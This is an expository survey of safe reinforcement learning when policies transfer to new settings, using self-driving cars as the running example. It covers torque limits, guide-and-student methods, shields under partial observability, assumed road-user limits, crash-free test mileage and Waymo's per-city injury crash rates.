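The policy has had the least chance to adapt when it first enters the new setting. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from simulated lane changing, where a policy crashed in 75 per cent of its runs before any training and 1 per cent at the end of training.

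A transferred policy starts from a better position, but further learning can make it worse. Each update changes how the car acts, so a collision rate measured before the update no longer applies afterwards. The usual way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) points out that this ensures the policy respects the limit once training has converged, but not before.

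Early failures can also distort later learning. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) attributes trained policies' excessive caution partly to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience. A policy that fails often at first overestimates the risk and stops exploring. For example, a car that has a few near misses on its first day might learn never to enter a busy junction.

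Researchers often split learning into two phases, as in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). The policy first trains in simulators where a catastrophe does no harm, then adapts to the target setting, where a car collision ends the run.

### Limiting force until the failure rate falls

Held and colleagues let a robot make mistakes in the new setting but limit how forcefully it can act while mistakes are common. Let $p_u$ be the share of time steps on which the robot violates a safety condition, and $d_{\max}$ the most damage that one violation can cause. The expected damage per step is then at most $p_u\,d_{\max}$. If $d_{\max}$ is proportional to the largest torque the motors may apply, and the units make the constant equal to 1, the torque limit that keeps expected damage below a chosen value $D_{\text{safe}}$ is

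$$T_{\lim}=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p_u+\Delta_1+\Delta_2}.$$

The two extra terms allow for violations that the next round of learning might add. The method works as follows:

1. The robot starts with a torque limit below $D_{\text{safe}}$, so the expected damage would be acceptable even if every step were a violation.
2. It attempts the task several times. The method counts the violations to estimate $p_u$ and then updates the policy.
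3. $\Delta_1$ is the probability that the policy asks for more torque than the old limit allowed. $\Delta_2$ is the share of the policy's action probabilities that the update can move. The method assumes that all these new actions are unsafe.
4. The formula gives the next torque limit, which may be lower than the last one and can rise by at most 5 per cent. The process then repeats.

Held and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated robot arm to swirl a cup without tilting it, then reduced the arm's masses and damping by a factor of 10 to 100. Expected damage stayed below the permitted value with the adjustable torque limit, but exceeded it in the early rounds with a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres. Leaving out either $\Delta_1$ or $\Delta_2$ also caused damage to exceed the permitted value.

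They then tested the method on a real robot with a cup full of almonds. Over 10,000 steps, or 8.3 minutes, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits. Because of friction in the arm, they had to start at 1.8 newton-metres, above the $D_{\text{safe}}$ of 1.3, so the starting condition in step 1 did not hold. The measured damage still stayed within the limit in all three learning runs.

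Held and colleagues suggest that a speed limit could serve the same purpose for a car. Their assumption about harm would need to change, because the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. Halving the failure rate would then justify driving only 1.4 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The rule can use a different formula for harm, but it still assumes that a lower limit means less damage. This assumption is false for a limit on braking force, and doubtful for a speed limit that makes a car crawl along a motorway.

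The allowance for updates also restricts the method to modest harms. With the settings used for learning in the new environment, $\Delta_2$ is about 0.13. Even if the robot never violates the condition, the formula requires the damage from a single violation to be less than about eight times the permitted average per step. A spilled cup can meet that requirement, but a collision that could kill someone can meet it only if the updates are so small that the policy hardly learns. For comparison, Held and colleagues give 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles as an example of a limit for cars.

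### A guide for safety and a student for the task

Instead of limiting one policy, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, use two. The guide learns to move around safely in the source setting, and the student learns the actual task in the target:

1. In the source, the guide receives a cost for every unsafe event but no reward for any task. It earns a bonus for the distance it moves, because otherwise it could satisfy the cost limit by standing still.
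2. In the target, the student learns from the task's reward plus a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would probably choose. The weight of this bonus rises when the student exceeds the cost limit and falls when it is safe.
3. The student controls each run at first. After the first step with a cost, the guide takes over until the end of the run.
4. The student learns from all the data. Weights on the guide's steps correct for the fact that the student might have acted differently.

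Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where a small simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They compared it with five alternatives, including learning from scratch and starting from a pre-trained policy. Only their method and one alternative stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and that alternative had access to an expert policy already trained on the target task. Pre-training alone did not prevent violations, so an old driving policy may also violate safety limits if it simply continues training in a new city.

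The hand-over rule mattered too. When Yang and colleagues instead reduced the guide's share of control at a constant rate, the method failed to stay safe in two of the three tasks. When the guide kept full control, data collection was safe, but the student did not learn a good policy from the data.

Under the accompanying theorem, a guide that meets the cost limit in the source also meets it in the target if there is a mapping from target states to source states that preserves the expected cost of every action under every policy. A target with different braking distances generally violates this condition.

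### Preparing the guide for different dynamics

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the assumption that the dynamics stay the same. They disturb the guide's training in the source so that it learns to cope with changes, and compare three ways of doing this:

- Random action noise mixes each of the guide's actions with a random one. A weight of 0.29 means that 29 per cent of the resulting action comes from the noise.
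- Adversarial perturbation mixes in the action of a second policy, which learns to make the guide's costs as high as possible.
- Entropy maximisation rewards the guide for keeping its choices varied, so that it experiences more situations and does not depend on one precise sequence of actions.

The tests used three tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Zubia and colleagues varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their source values, in 64 combinations. The table gives each guide's expected cost in the worst combination, with the average over all combinations in brackets.

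| Guide's training | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight movable objects (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 805 (317) | 863 (269) | 537 (89) |
| Random noise, weight 0.29 | 3.2 (0.1) | 96 (18) | 859 (168) |
| Adversary, weight 0.29 | 39 (2.7) | 234 (53) | 700 (144) |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.001 | 594 (13) | 551 (59) | 878 (186) |

Random noise worked very well in the easiest task. In the two harder tasks, no guide at any tested weight met the cost limit, even on average. Zubia and colleagues trained too few guides to say which weight is best, and the results did not improve steadily with more noise. For example, the worst-case cost in the hardest task was 90 at a weight of 0.12 and 859 at 0.29.

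A guide that is safe on its own may also be a poor teacher. The same study compared the cost of the student's first round of guided training with the cost of learning from scratch. For students that choose their actions partly at random, the guides reduced this cost on average in most cases. But in the worst combination of mass and friction, every guide increased it, by 19 to 264 per cent. Students with deterministic policies did better, with average reductions of 72 to 92 per cent, but they needed a lot of added noise. Without it, they tended to repeat the same actions until they reached states from which the guide could not rescue them.

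The method did best in one full training run, where the robot was 1.5 times as heavy, friction was halved, and the task had five hazards. A student whose guide was trained with noise was almost completely safe from the first round, unlike a student with an ordinary guide.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zubia and colleagues also prove a transfer theorem. Let $P^{\diamond}$ be the source's transition model and $U$ the set of transition models that the target might have. A mapping removes information irrelevant to safety, such as the direction of the goal, and turns each target model $P$ into a model $P^{\dagger}$ on the source's states. Theorem 1 states that there is a radius $\delta$ with the following property: if a policy meets the cost limit under every model within $\delta$ of $P^{\diamond}$, it also meets the limit in every target in $U$. The target's limit must be no stricter than the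 source's. The proof sets

$$\delta=\max_{P\in U}\|P^{\dagger}-P^{\diamond}\|,$$

which is the distance from the source to the farthest possible target. The policy is safe at every distance up to $\delta$, every target lies within that distance, and so the policy is safe in every target.

The argument is correct and justifies training the guide on a wider range of dynamics, but it does not specify how wide the range must be. Suppose that only tyre grip varies, and that it is 1.0 in the source and between 0.5 and 1.2 in the target. Then $\delta$ is 0.5, and the guide must be safe for every grip from 0.5 to 1.5. Engineers must know the lowest grip in the new city to calculate $\delta$, and if the car meets ice with a grip of 0.2, the theorem no longer applies.

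They would also have to show that the guide is safe throughout the radius. Training with action noise is not enough, because the relation between the noise weight and $\delta$ is known only in special cases. If the radius is large, there may be no policy that is both safe and useful. Zubia and colleagues note that in their tasks a robot can always meet the limit by doing nothing, which is rarely an option in moving traffic.

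For a car, it also matters that the theorem covers only expected cost and assumes that the policy observes the full state. In the experiments, the robot's simulated lidar passes through objects, so no object can block its view of another. Engineers could try to apply the theorem to beliefs instead of states, but they would need a corrected filter.

A more practical bound comes from As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, who train on randomly varied simulators, as in domain randomization. They prove that

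$$C_{\text{real}}\le \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{sim}}]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[W_1],$$

where $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ are the expected costs in reality and in simulation, $L_C$ limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $L_C=1$ per metre, an average mismatch of one millimetre adds 0.019 to the cost. The formula also explains why a policy that is safe on average across simulators can be unsafe in reality, since the second term is missing from that average.

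Without real data, As and colleagues cannot measure $W_1$, so they estimate it from how much the simulators' predictions of the next state differ. They penalize the policy where the predictions differ, which leads it to avoid those situations. Engineers can calculate this estimate, and the method kept two real robots within their safety limits without any training on them. But the estimate works only if reality resembles the simulators. If none of them includes a scooter riding against the traffic, they all predict a clear lane, and the penalty is small even though the prediction is wrong.

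### Handing over before the cost occurs

In the guide-and-student method, the guide takes over only after a cost. This can work when the cost is for a near miss, such as driving too close to another vehicle, because the guide can restore the gap before anything worse happens. When the cost is for a collision, the guide takes over too late to prevent it.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, hand over earlier. Their method, SOOPER, also has a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action of the learning policy, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the car takes this action and the cautious policy then drives. The learning policy may act only if the total is below the budget $d$:

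$$\text{cost so far}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

For example, suppose the budget is 1.0 and the run has already used 0.3 of it. If the discounted pessimistic estimate after the proposed action is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 0.8, the total is 1.1 and the cautious policy takes over immediately.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every learning episode, including the first. A car needs this kind of guarantee in its first hours, but the guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The cautious policy must already be safe for every transition model that the engineers consider plausible, and the true model must be one of them. The method also needs the true state at every step. At a blocked junction, the estimate $Q$ would depend on whether a vehicle is behind the house, which the car cannot observe.

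### Two driving studies

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* introduced a second network, the steps-to-cost model, that predicts how soon a violation is likely to occur. The learning policy receives this prediction along with its usual inputs. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, from December 2025, applies the idea to driving. The MetaDrive simulator recreated recorded scenes from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets, with other vehicles that react to the car. The model predicted violations up to 60 steps ahead, and each step in a collision or off the road added 2 units of cost.

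The study added the model to five standard algorithms for learning under cost limits. It then tested the policies zero-shot on the other dataset, so the results cover the first drives in a new setting, not further learning there. The table gives the average cost per scene, without and with the predictions.

| Algorithm | Waymo to nuPlan | nuPlan to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.13 → 0.86 | 2.12 → 2.63 |
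| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.85 → 1.61 | 3.49 → 1.45 |
| TRPO-PID | 9.70 → 3.25 | 2.95 → 5.43 |
| OnCRPO | 2.50 → 4.56 | 7.61 → 3.81 |
| P3O | 3.23 → 1.79 | 2.22 → 2.68 |

The predictions lowered the cost in six of the ten cases and raised it in the other four. Some of the reductions came with less successful driving. With P3O, the car reached its destination in 56 per cent of nuPlan scenes, down from 75 per cent. The predictions helped more clearly when the researchers added random noise to the lidar readings. Even fairly low noise raised the cost of the CPO policy from about 2 to more than 10, but the cost stayed below 3 with the predictions.

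In their June 2026 study, Huang and colleagues continue training in the target setting, adapting the guide-and-student method to motorway lane changes in a modified version of the simulator highway-env. The cost begins when the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of travel, so the guide, which they call the teacher, can take over before a collision. The threshold for taking over rises as the student needs less help. The student is also penalised for actions that the teacher considers unlikely, and learns less from the teacher's actions if it would be unlikely to choose them itself.

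After 500,000 steps of training, they measured how often each policy crashed at three traffic densities and in a replay of traffic recorded on a Californian motorway. The table gives the percentage of runs with a crash.

| Method | Low | Medium | High | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher guidance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Expert-guided learning (EGPO) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Further training of the old policy | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
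| PPO-Lagrangian, from scratch | 5 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, from scratch | 6 | 8 | 9 | 39 |

The teacher alone crashed in 1 per cent of runs at medium density. The final student matched this crash rate and drove faster, at 21.8 metres per second compared with the teacher's 18.8. With only a fixed hand-over rule and none of the additions to the basic method, the crash rate was between 34 and 39 per cent. In recorded traffic, the advantage over further training of the old policy almost disappeared. The replayed drivers could not brake for the car, which may have caused some of the crashes in recorded traffic.

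Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the reward of the combined teacher and student can differ from the teacher's own. The limit applies to reward, not collisions, and they do not claim a formal safety guarantee. With their discount factor of 0.99 and five actions, the limit is smaller than the range of possible rewards only if more than 99.4 per cent of the disagreement between the two policies occurs while the teacher is driving.

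### Learning when the state or the cost is hidden

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove a result for learning under an expected-cost limit when the state is hidden. Their policy uses only the last $l$ actions and the observations around them. If each new action and reading reduces the distance between any two beliefs to at most $1-\kappa$ times its previous value, ignoring older history changes the expected cost by at most

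$$\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Engineers can subtract this error from the cost limit during training. A policy that meets the tighter limit in the simplified model then also meets the original limit. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\kappa=0.5$, an error below 0.0001 requires a window of 23 steps. Even with two possible readings and three actions, there are more than $10^{18}$ such windows, and the method stores a separate entry for each. Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 49 cells. The condition on beliefs also fails at the junction with the parked truck.

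The guarantee for the learning process applies to the average over all the policies that the method tries, so collisions could be much more frequent in the first hours. For example, if 1,000 successive policies together average one collision per hundred trips, the first ten could crash on every trip and the rest never crash.

Zaccaria and colleagues hide the state from the learner but still give it the cost of each step. A simulator can always supply that cost because it tracks every vehicle's position, but a real car has to work it out from its sensors. If fog hides another vehicle, the car may pass just in front of it and record no cost. The missed detection that causes the near miss also keeps it out of the data, so the recorded near misses are mostly those in which the car detected the other vehicle.

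Unrecorded violations affect each method differently. If the car records only 60 per cent of its violations, Held and colleagues' rule (without the two allowances) sets the limit at 1.67 times the correct value, and the expected damage is 1.67 times the permitted value. In the guide-and-student method, the guide does not take over after an unrecorded near miss. A steps-to-cost model learns from an unrecorded near miss that the situation was safe.

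*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes monitored Markov decision processes, which can hide the reward, from POMDPs, which hide the state. A car at a junction with a blocked view faces both problems. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a cautious learner that tries an action often enough to establish that its outcome is unobservable, then assumes the worst about it. For a car, these trials could be dangerous, and the worst-case assumption could stop it from ever using a junction where part of the road stays hidden.

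The car could instead calculate an expected cost from its belief, but any error in the filter would carry over into that estimate. At the foggy junction, for example, the old filter would make the car underestimate the cost of pulling out by a factor of almost 60. A roadside camera or a safety driver could report near misses that the car's sensors failed to record, if they can see the part of the road that the car cannot.

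## Blocking unsafe actions at run time, and when the block still holds

Before each decision, a shield removes every action after which a collision could become unavoidable, and the policy chooses among the rest. Unlike an expected-cost limit, such a shield must prevent all collisions, even while the policy is still learning. Its guarantee does not depend on the policy, so engineers can use the same shield with an old or retrained policy. In a transfer, they only have to check whether the shield is still valid.

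### Tracking which states are possible

To avoid unsafe states with probability one, the car needs to know which states are possible, but not how probable they are. The possible states form the support of the belief, $B$. After action $a$ and reading $o$, the new support is

$$B'=\{\,s' : Z(o\mid s')>0 \text{ and } T(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\,\}.$$

This is the ordinary belief update with every probability replaced by whether it is above zero. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) calls a belief winning if some policy that starts from it meets the safety requirement with probability one. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, so the calculation can use supports alone. The winning region is the set of all winning supports.

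The calculation must use sets of states because an action is safe only if it works for every state the car might be in. Suppose an obstacle lies in either the left or the right half of the lane, and the car is too close to stop. The car could steer round the obstacle if it knew which side the obstacle was on, but no single action is safe in both cases.

If the requirement is only to avoid unsafe states, engineers can find the winning region by elimination. They start with all the sets that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly remove any set from which every available action could lead outside the remaining collection, until there are none left to remove. The shield allows an action only if every reading that could follow it leads to a set in the winning region.

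### A junction worked out by hand

Suppose a car waits to cross a side road, and time runs in one-second steps. The nearest vehicle on the side road is two seconds from the junction, one second from it, inside it, or absent. Vehicles never brake, new ones always appear two seconds away, and the road is empty one second after a vehicle has been in the junction. The car needs two seconds to cross and cannot stop on the way.

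The unsafe states are those in which the car and another vehicle are in the junction together. Elimination also removes every set in which the car has just entered the junction and a vehicle may be one second away, because that vehicle will arrive before the car has left. It removes no other sets, since the car can always wait at the line (the model assumes that nobody drives into it from behind). The shield therefore lets the car set off only if no vehicle can be one or two seconds away.

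From the line, a house hides any vehicle that is two seconds away. If the car creeps forward, it can see that far.

| Car's position and reading | Where a vehicle may be | Crossing allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| At the line on arrival, nothing seen | Absent or two seconds away | No |
| At the line, vehicle one second away | One second away | No |
| At the line, vehicle in the junction | In the junction | Yes |
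| Crept forward, nothing seen | Absent | Yes |
| Crept forward, vehicle two seconds away | Two seconds away | No |

What the shield allows also depends on earlier readings. One second after a vehicle was in the junction, the road must be empty, so the shield lets the car cross even from the line. If the car waits another second, a new vehicle could be two seconds away, and the shield blocks the crossing again.

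### Which changes the shield survives

The shield calculation used no probabilities, so the shield stays the same and remains valid even if the chance that a new vehicle appears rises from 5 per cent per second in the source to 50 per cent in the target. The earlier bound on added collision risk grows with model error at every step, so it would be almost useless here after three decisions.

Carr and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. In both, the source and target may differ only in their transition probabilities and rewards. With $\hat T$ for the source's transition model and $T$ for the target's, they are:

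- A reach-avoid shield, which also keeps the car's goal reachable, remains valid if exactly the same transitions are possible in both settings: $T(s'\mid s,a)>0$ if and only if $\hat T(s'\mid s,a)>0$.
- An avoid-only shield remains valid if the source model includes every transition that is possible in the target: $T(s'\mid s,a)>0$ implies $\hat T(s'\mid s,a)>0$. The source model may include others as well.

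The paper's sentence introducing the avoid-only theorem reverses the inclusion, but the formal definition is correct. Extra transitions in the source model only make the tracked set larger than necessary. An action that is safe for a set is also safe for every subset, so the car has fewer actions to choose from but stays safe. But a missing transition can leave the true state out of the tracked set.

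Suppose some drivers in the target city go so fast that they can be out of sight one moment and one second away the next. The old shield lets the car cross after it has crept forward and seen no vehicle, so one of these drivers can hit it, even if only one driver in a million is that fast.

If the source model includes fast drivers, the shield lets the car set off only while another vehicle is in the junction. The car remains safe in a city without fast drivers, but if the side road there is closed to traffic, no vehicle ever passes and the car waits forever. In the source model, vehicles kept coming, so the car would eventually have crossed with probability one. A guarantee of reaching the goal therefore needs the same possible transitions in both settings.

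A shield also avoids the old filter's problem, because it updates the support using only the list of possible transitions and readings. If that list is still right in the target, the source's filter tracks the correct set of possible states there without new probabilities.

### Sensors that can miss

Both theorems assume that the two settings have the same observation model. In the source model for the junction example, the car cannot miss a vehicle once it has crept forward. If fog in the target setting hides a vehicle that is two seconds away, the shield treats the road as empty and allows the crossing.

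A change in the miss rate does not invalidate the shield if the source model already treats misses as possible, because the support update checks only whether $Z(o\mid s')$ is above zero. But this also makes the shield extremely cautious. In the earlier fog example, five clear looks reduced the belief in a hidden vehicle to 0.44 per cent, and the policy let the car go. The support still contains the hidden vehicle after any number of clear looks, so the shield never lets the car go. This is why it remains valid in clear air and in fog, and with independent or correlated misses.

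Engineers may accept a model that leaves out some very rare events. As long as none of those events happens, the drive is possible under the source model, and the shield keeps it safe. If the excluded transitions and readings have a combined probability of at most $q$ at each step, the collision probability over $H$ steps is at most $1-(1-q)^H$. For $q=10^{-6}$ and ten decisions a second, this bound is 3.5 per cent over an hour. Unlike the earlier bound, it does not depend on differences in the probabilities of events that the source model includes.

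### Tests and computing time

Carr and colleagues trained policies in six small grid worlds. In one of them, a robot crosses a maze and can tell only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. The table gives the average number of episodes, out of 5,000, that had a safety violation.

| Use of the shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
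| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

A policy trained with a shield can be much safer than one trained without it, but the guarantee ends when engineers remove the shield. These experiments did not include moving a shield to a setting with different probabilities, so the evidence for transfer comes only from the proof.

Shields also helped the policies learn, because episodes no longer ended in early crashes. In the maze, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In another task, a rover had to reach its destination without running out of energy. The shield sent it back to recharge whenever it might run out, so in very short episodes it never arrived, while an unshielded rover often did by risking running out of energy.

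The main practical obstacle is computing the winning region, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the size of the model. A maze with only 65 states has about $3\times10^{17}$ possible supports. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their program searches for simple policies that win from many supports at once, adds those supports to the region, and uses them as shortcuts in the next search. It took 30 seconds for the 65-state maze and 12 minutes for a model with 13,021 states. A standard program that analysed every support solved only three of the twelve test problems within limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes. The faster method may overlook some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but never unsafe.

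For larger models, the problem has to be divided. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split a model into parts, compute a shield for each, and allow only the actions that all the shields permit. For a model with 49,235 states, computing the separate shields took 77 minutes, while a single shield for the whole model was still unfinished after 28 hours. The paper describes the gain in scale as two orders of magnitude. But among the models whose full size it lists, the largest for which a single shield was computed had 10,368 states, so the listed sizes show about a fivefold gain.

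Splitting the model can also leave a car with no permitted action when it enters a neighbouring part. The proof shows that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but not that a permitted action always exists. If the shields block every action, a robot on a grid can stop, but a moving car will continue for some distance whatever the shield does.

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) prevent this by working backwards from the goal. An exit from one part counts as safe only if it leads into the winning region of the next. They added such shields to a planner that simulates many possible futures before each action. Without a shield, the planner entered unsafe states in every test problem, including one where it did so 192 times per run. With shields, it never entered an unsafe state, even in a model with 1.2 million states.

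In that largest model, the planning time per action rose from 0.87 seconds to 1.33–1.40 seconds. The loss of performance depended on how Sheng and colleagues applied the shield. The unshielded planner had an average return of 1,008. The return fell to −119 when the shield checked only the next action, because the planner still based its estimates on unsafe futures, and to 540 when the shield checked every simulated action.

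Sheng and colleagues' planner represents the belief by a sample of possible states, and they warn that the sample may miss an unsafe one. With 10,000 independent samples, a hidden vehicle that is present with probability 1 in 100,000 is absent from the sample about 90 per cent of the time. The shield then receives a support that leaves out the vehicle. The protection therefore depends on probabilities again, because the sample is more likely to miss rarer hazards. Tracking the support exactly avoids the problem.

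### Allowing a small risk

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, permit actions with a small calculated risk. Their method works as follows:

1. A program calculates $P_S(s,a)$, the probability that the car reaches its goal without a collision if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then drives as safely as possible. The model contains the car, one other car and one pedestrian, all in known positions, and has about 23 million states.
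2. Five recurrent networks estimate where hidden road users are and whether they are present. Their five answers serve as the belief.
3. If there are more road users, the method goes through every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and uses the lowest probability of success. It always includes an unseen car and an unseen pedestrian.
4. A trained policy chooses among the actions whose probability of success is above a threshold $\lambda$. If there are none, the car takes the safest action available.

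In 10,000 simulations, policies with this restriction had no collisions, which is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.03 per cent if the runs were independent. In the busiest scenario, which had noisy sensors and blocked views, the trained policy crossed about as quickly with the restriction as without it, and about twice as fast as a set of handwritten rules. The simulated traffic followed the model used to calculate $P_S$, so the tests provide little evidence about safety in a new setting.

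This protection depends on the probabilities. Suppose an approaching driver fails to brake for the car pulling out 0.1 per cent of the time in the source and 5 per cent of the time in the target. With a safety threshold of 99.5 per cent, the old table allows the car to pull out in both settings. In the target, the car then crashes ten times as often as the threshold permits. A shield for certain avoidance would block the action in both settings, because the driver could fail to brake in either.

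Even in the source setting, $\lambda$ limits only the risk of one action followed by the safest possible driving. It doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip, because the policy may take another risky action at the next step. With $\lambda=0.99$, ten successive actions that each carry a risk of almost 1 per cent can add up to a risk of about 9.6 per cent. The method also relies on QMDP, which overestimates the probability of success when the car still won't be able to see round the corner after its next action.

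Deciding whether a policy can keep the probability of collision below an exact limit is harder than deciding whether one can avoid collisions with certainty. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) notes that no program can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy that stays safe forever with a probability above a given threshold. But checking whether a particular finite-state controller meets the threshold takes only polynomial time in the size of the model and the controller. Engineers who have a model of the target setting can therefore check an old controller against it without solving the whole problem again.

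Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that, in a finite model, a drive that stays safe forever must at some point reach a belief from which safety is certain, except for a set of drives with total probability zero. Being parked at the destination is one example. If no such belief exists and the driving never ends, the car eventually crashes with probability one, however small the risk at each step. A limit on the probability of a crash over an endless drive can therefore be met only if the car can reach a situation in which it is certainly safe.

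### Assumed limits on other road users

A shield must assume a top speed for hidden vehicles, or it would never allow a crossing at a junction where the view is blocked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, calculates safe distances from assumed limits on how hard vehicles accelerate and brake. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, sets out the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider.

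Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to cross a road and can see 60 metres along it. A hidden vehicle at a steady 50 km/h covers 56 metres in that time, so the view is long enough. At 80 km/h the vehicle covers 89 metres, and the view is too short. A shield built with a limit of 50 km/h would permit the crossing in both cases.

The 60-metre view is sufficient for steady speeds up to 54 km/h, however heavy the traffic. But other changes can use up the margin:

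- If a hidden driver starts at 50 km/h and accelerates at 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 72 metres in 4 seconds.
- If engineers move the system to a loaded van that needs 5 seconds to cross, a vehicle at a steady 50 km/h covers 69 metres.

In either case, the shield needs new limits even if the road and its speed limit are the same.

A shield can protect against deliberately hostile behaviour if that behaviour is limited. *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) treats a pedestrian as an opponent who ignores traffic lights and always makes the worst move for the car, but who can move only one junction for every two moves of the car. One of the paper's rules forbids the car to drive straight through two junctions in a row when the pedestrian is within one space. On a small grid of streets, computing the permitted actions took 1.25 seconds,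 and planning a route past traffic lights that the car could not yet see took another 350 seconds.

The rule holds whatever the pedestrian's habits, because the model assigns no probabilities to the pedestrian's choices. It would fail for a cyclist who covers two junctions in the time allowed for one. The method also assumes the car always has the pedestrian's relative position, so it does not cover someone hidden behind a parked van.

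Stricter assumptions make a shield valid in more places, but they also make the car less useful. If engineers assume traffic may travel at 80 km/h everywhere, the car will not cross with a 60-metre view, even on a road where nobody exceeds 50 km/h. It can creep forward for a better view, turn in the other direction or take another route, but at some junctions none of these may be possible. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their rule of using the worst combination of road users may likewise be too cautious in crowded places.

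Engineers can instead set a limit for each road and measure how often drivers exceed it. Suppose at most one vehicle at a time can be just out of sight, and one driver in 1,000 exceeds 54 km/h, whether or not an automated car is waiting. If the other assumptions hold, a crossing with the 60-metre view then leads to a collision at most 0.1 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one driver in 1,000 exceeds 54 km/h, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 independent vehicles and find none above that speed. To show that no more than one in a million does, they would need about 3 million.

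## Testing in the new setting and the record of driverless fleets

The rule for rare events that gives the figures of 3,000 and 3 million vehicles also applies to crashes per mile. Road tests in the target setting measure the crash rate directly, so engineers don't need to know how the transition or observation model has changed. The main difficulty is driving enough miles.

### How many miles without a crash

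Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per million miles. The probability of driving $n$ million miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the true rate were one per million miles or more, this probability would be at most $e^{-n}$. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, engineers need $e^{-n}\le0.05$, which gives

$$n\ge\ln 20\approx3.0.$$

They therefore need about 3 million crash-free miles. This figure comes from the statistical rule of three, under which the upper limit on the rate after $n$ miles without an event is about $3/n$. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 300 days.

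If one crash occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 million miles, and with two crashes, to 6.3 million. A car that meets the target can easily fail the crash-free version of the test. If its true crash rate is 0.5 per million miles, it has a 78 per cent chance of at least one crash in the first 3 million. Testing against the limit that Held and colleagues mention, 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles, would take 3 billion crash-free miles.

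The rule also assumes that the test miles resemble the later ones. Tests in a dry summer provide little evidence about winter. A software update changes the policy, so strictly the count should start again. Simulated miles cannot replace the missing road miles, for the same reason that benchmark scores do not establish a failure rate on roads.

### The crash record by city

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other American operators do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an insurance-funded road safety institute. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives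 injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate is more informative about transfer than the percentage. It varies by a factor of 1.7 between areas, while the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4, so much of the variation in the last column comes from differences in the human rate. Atlanta's rate is based on only seven crashes, and its true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7. Even so, there is no sign that injury crashes became several times more frequent when the fleet moved to newer cities. Waymo chose these cities and prepared for them,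 so these were not zero-shot transfers.

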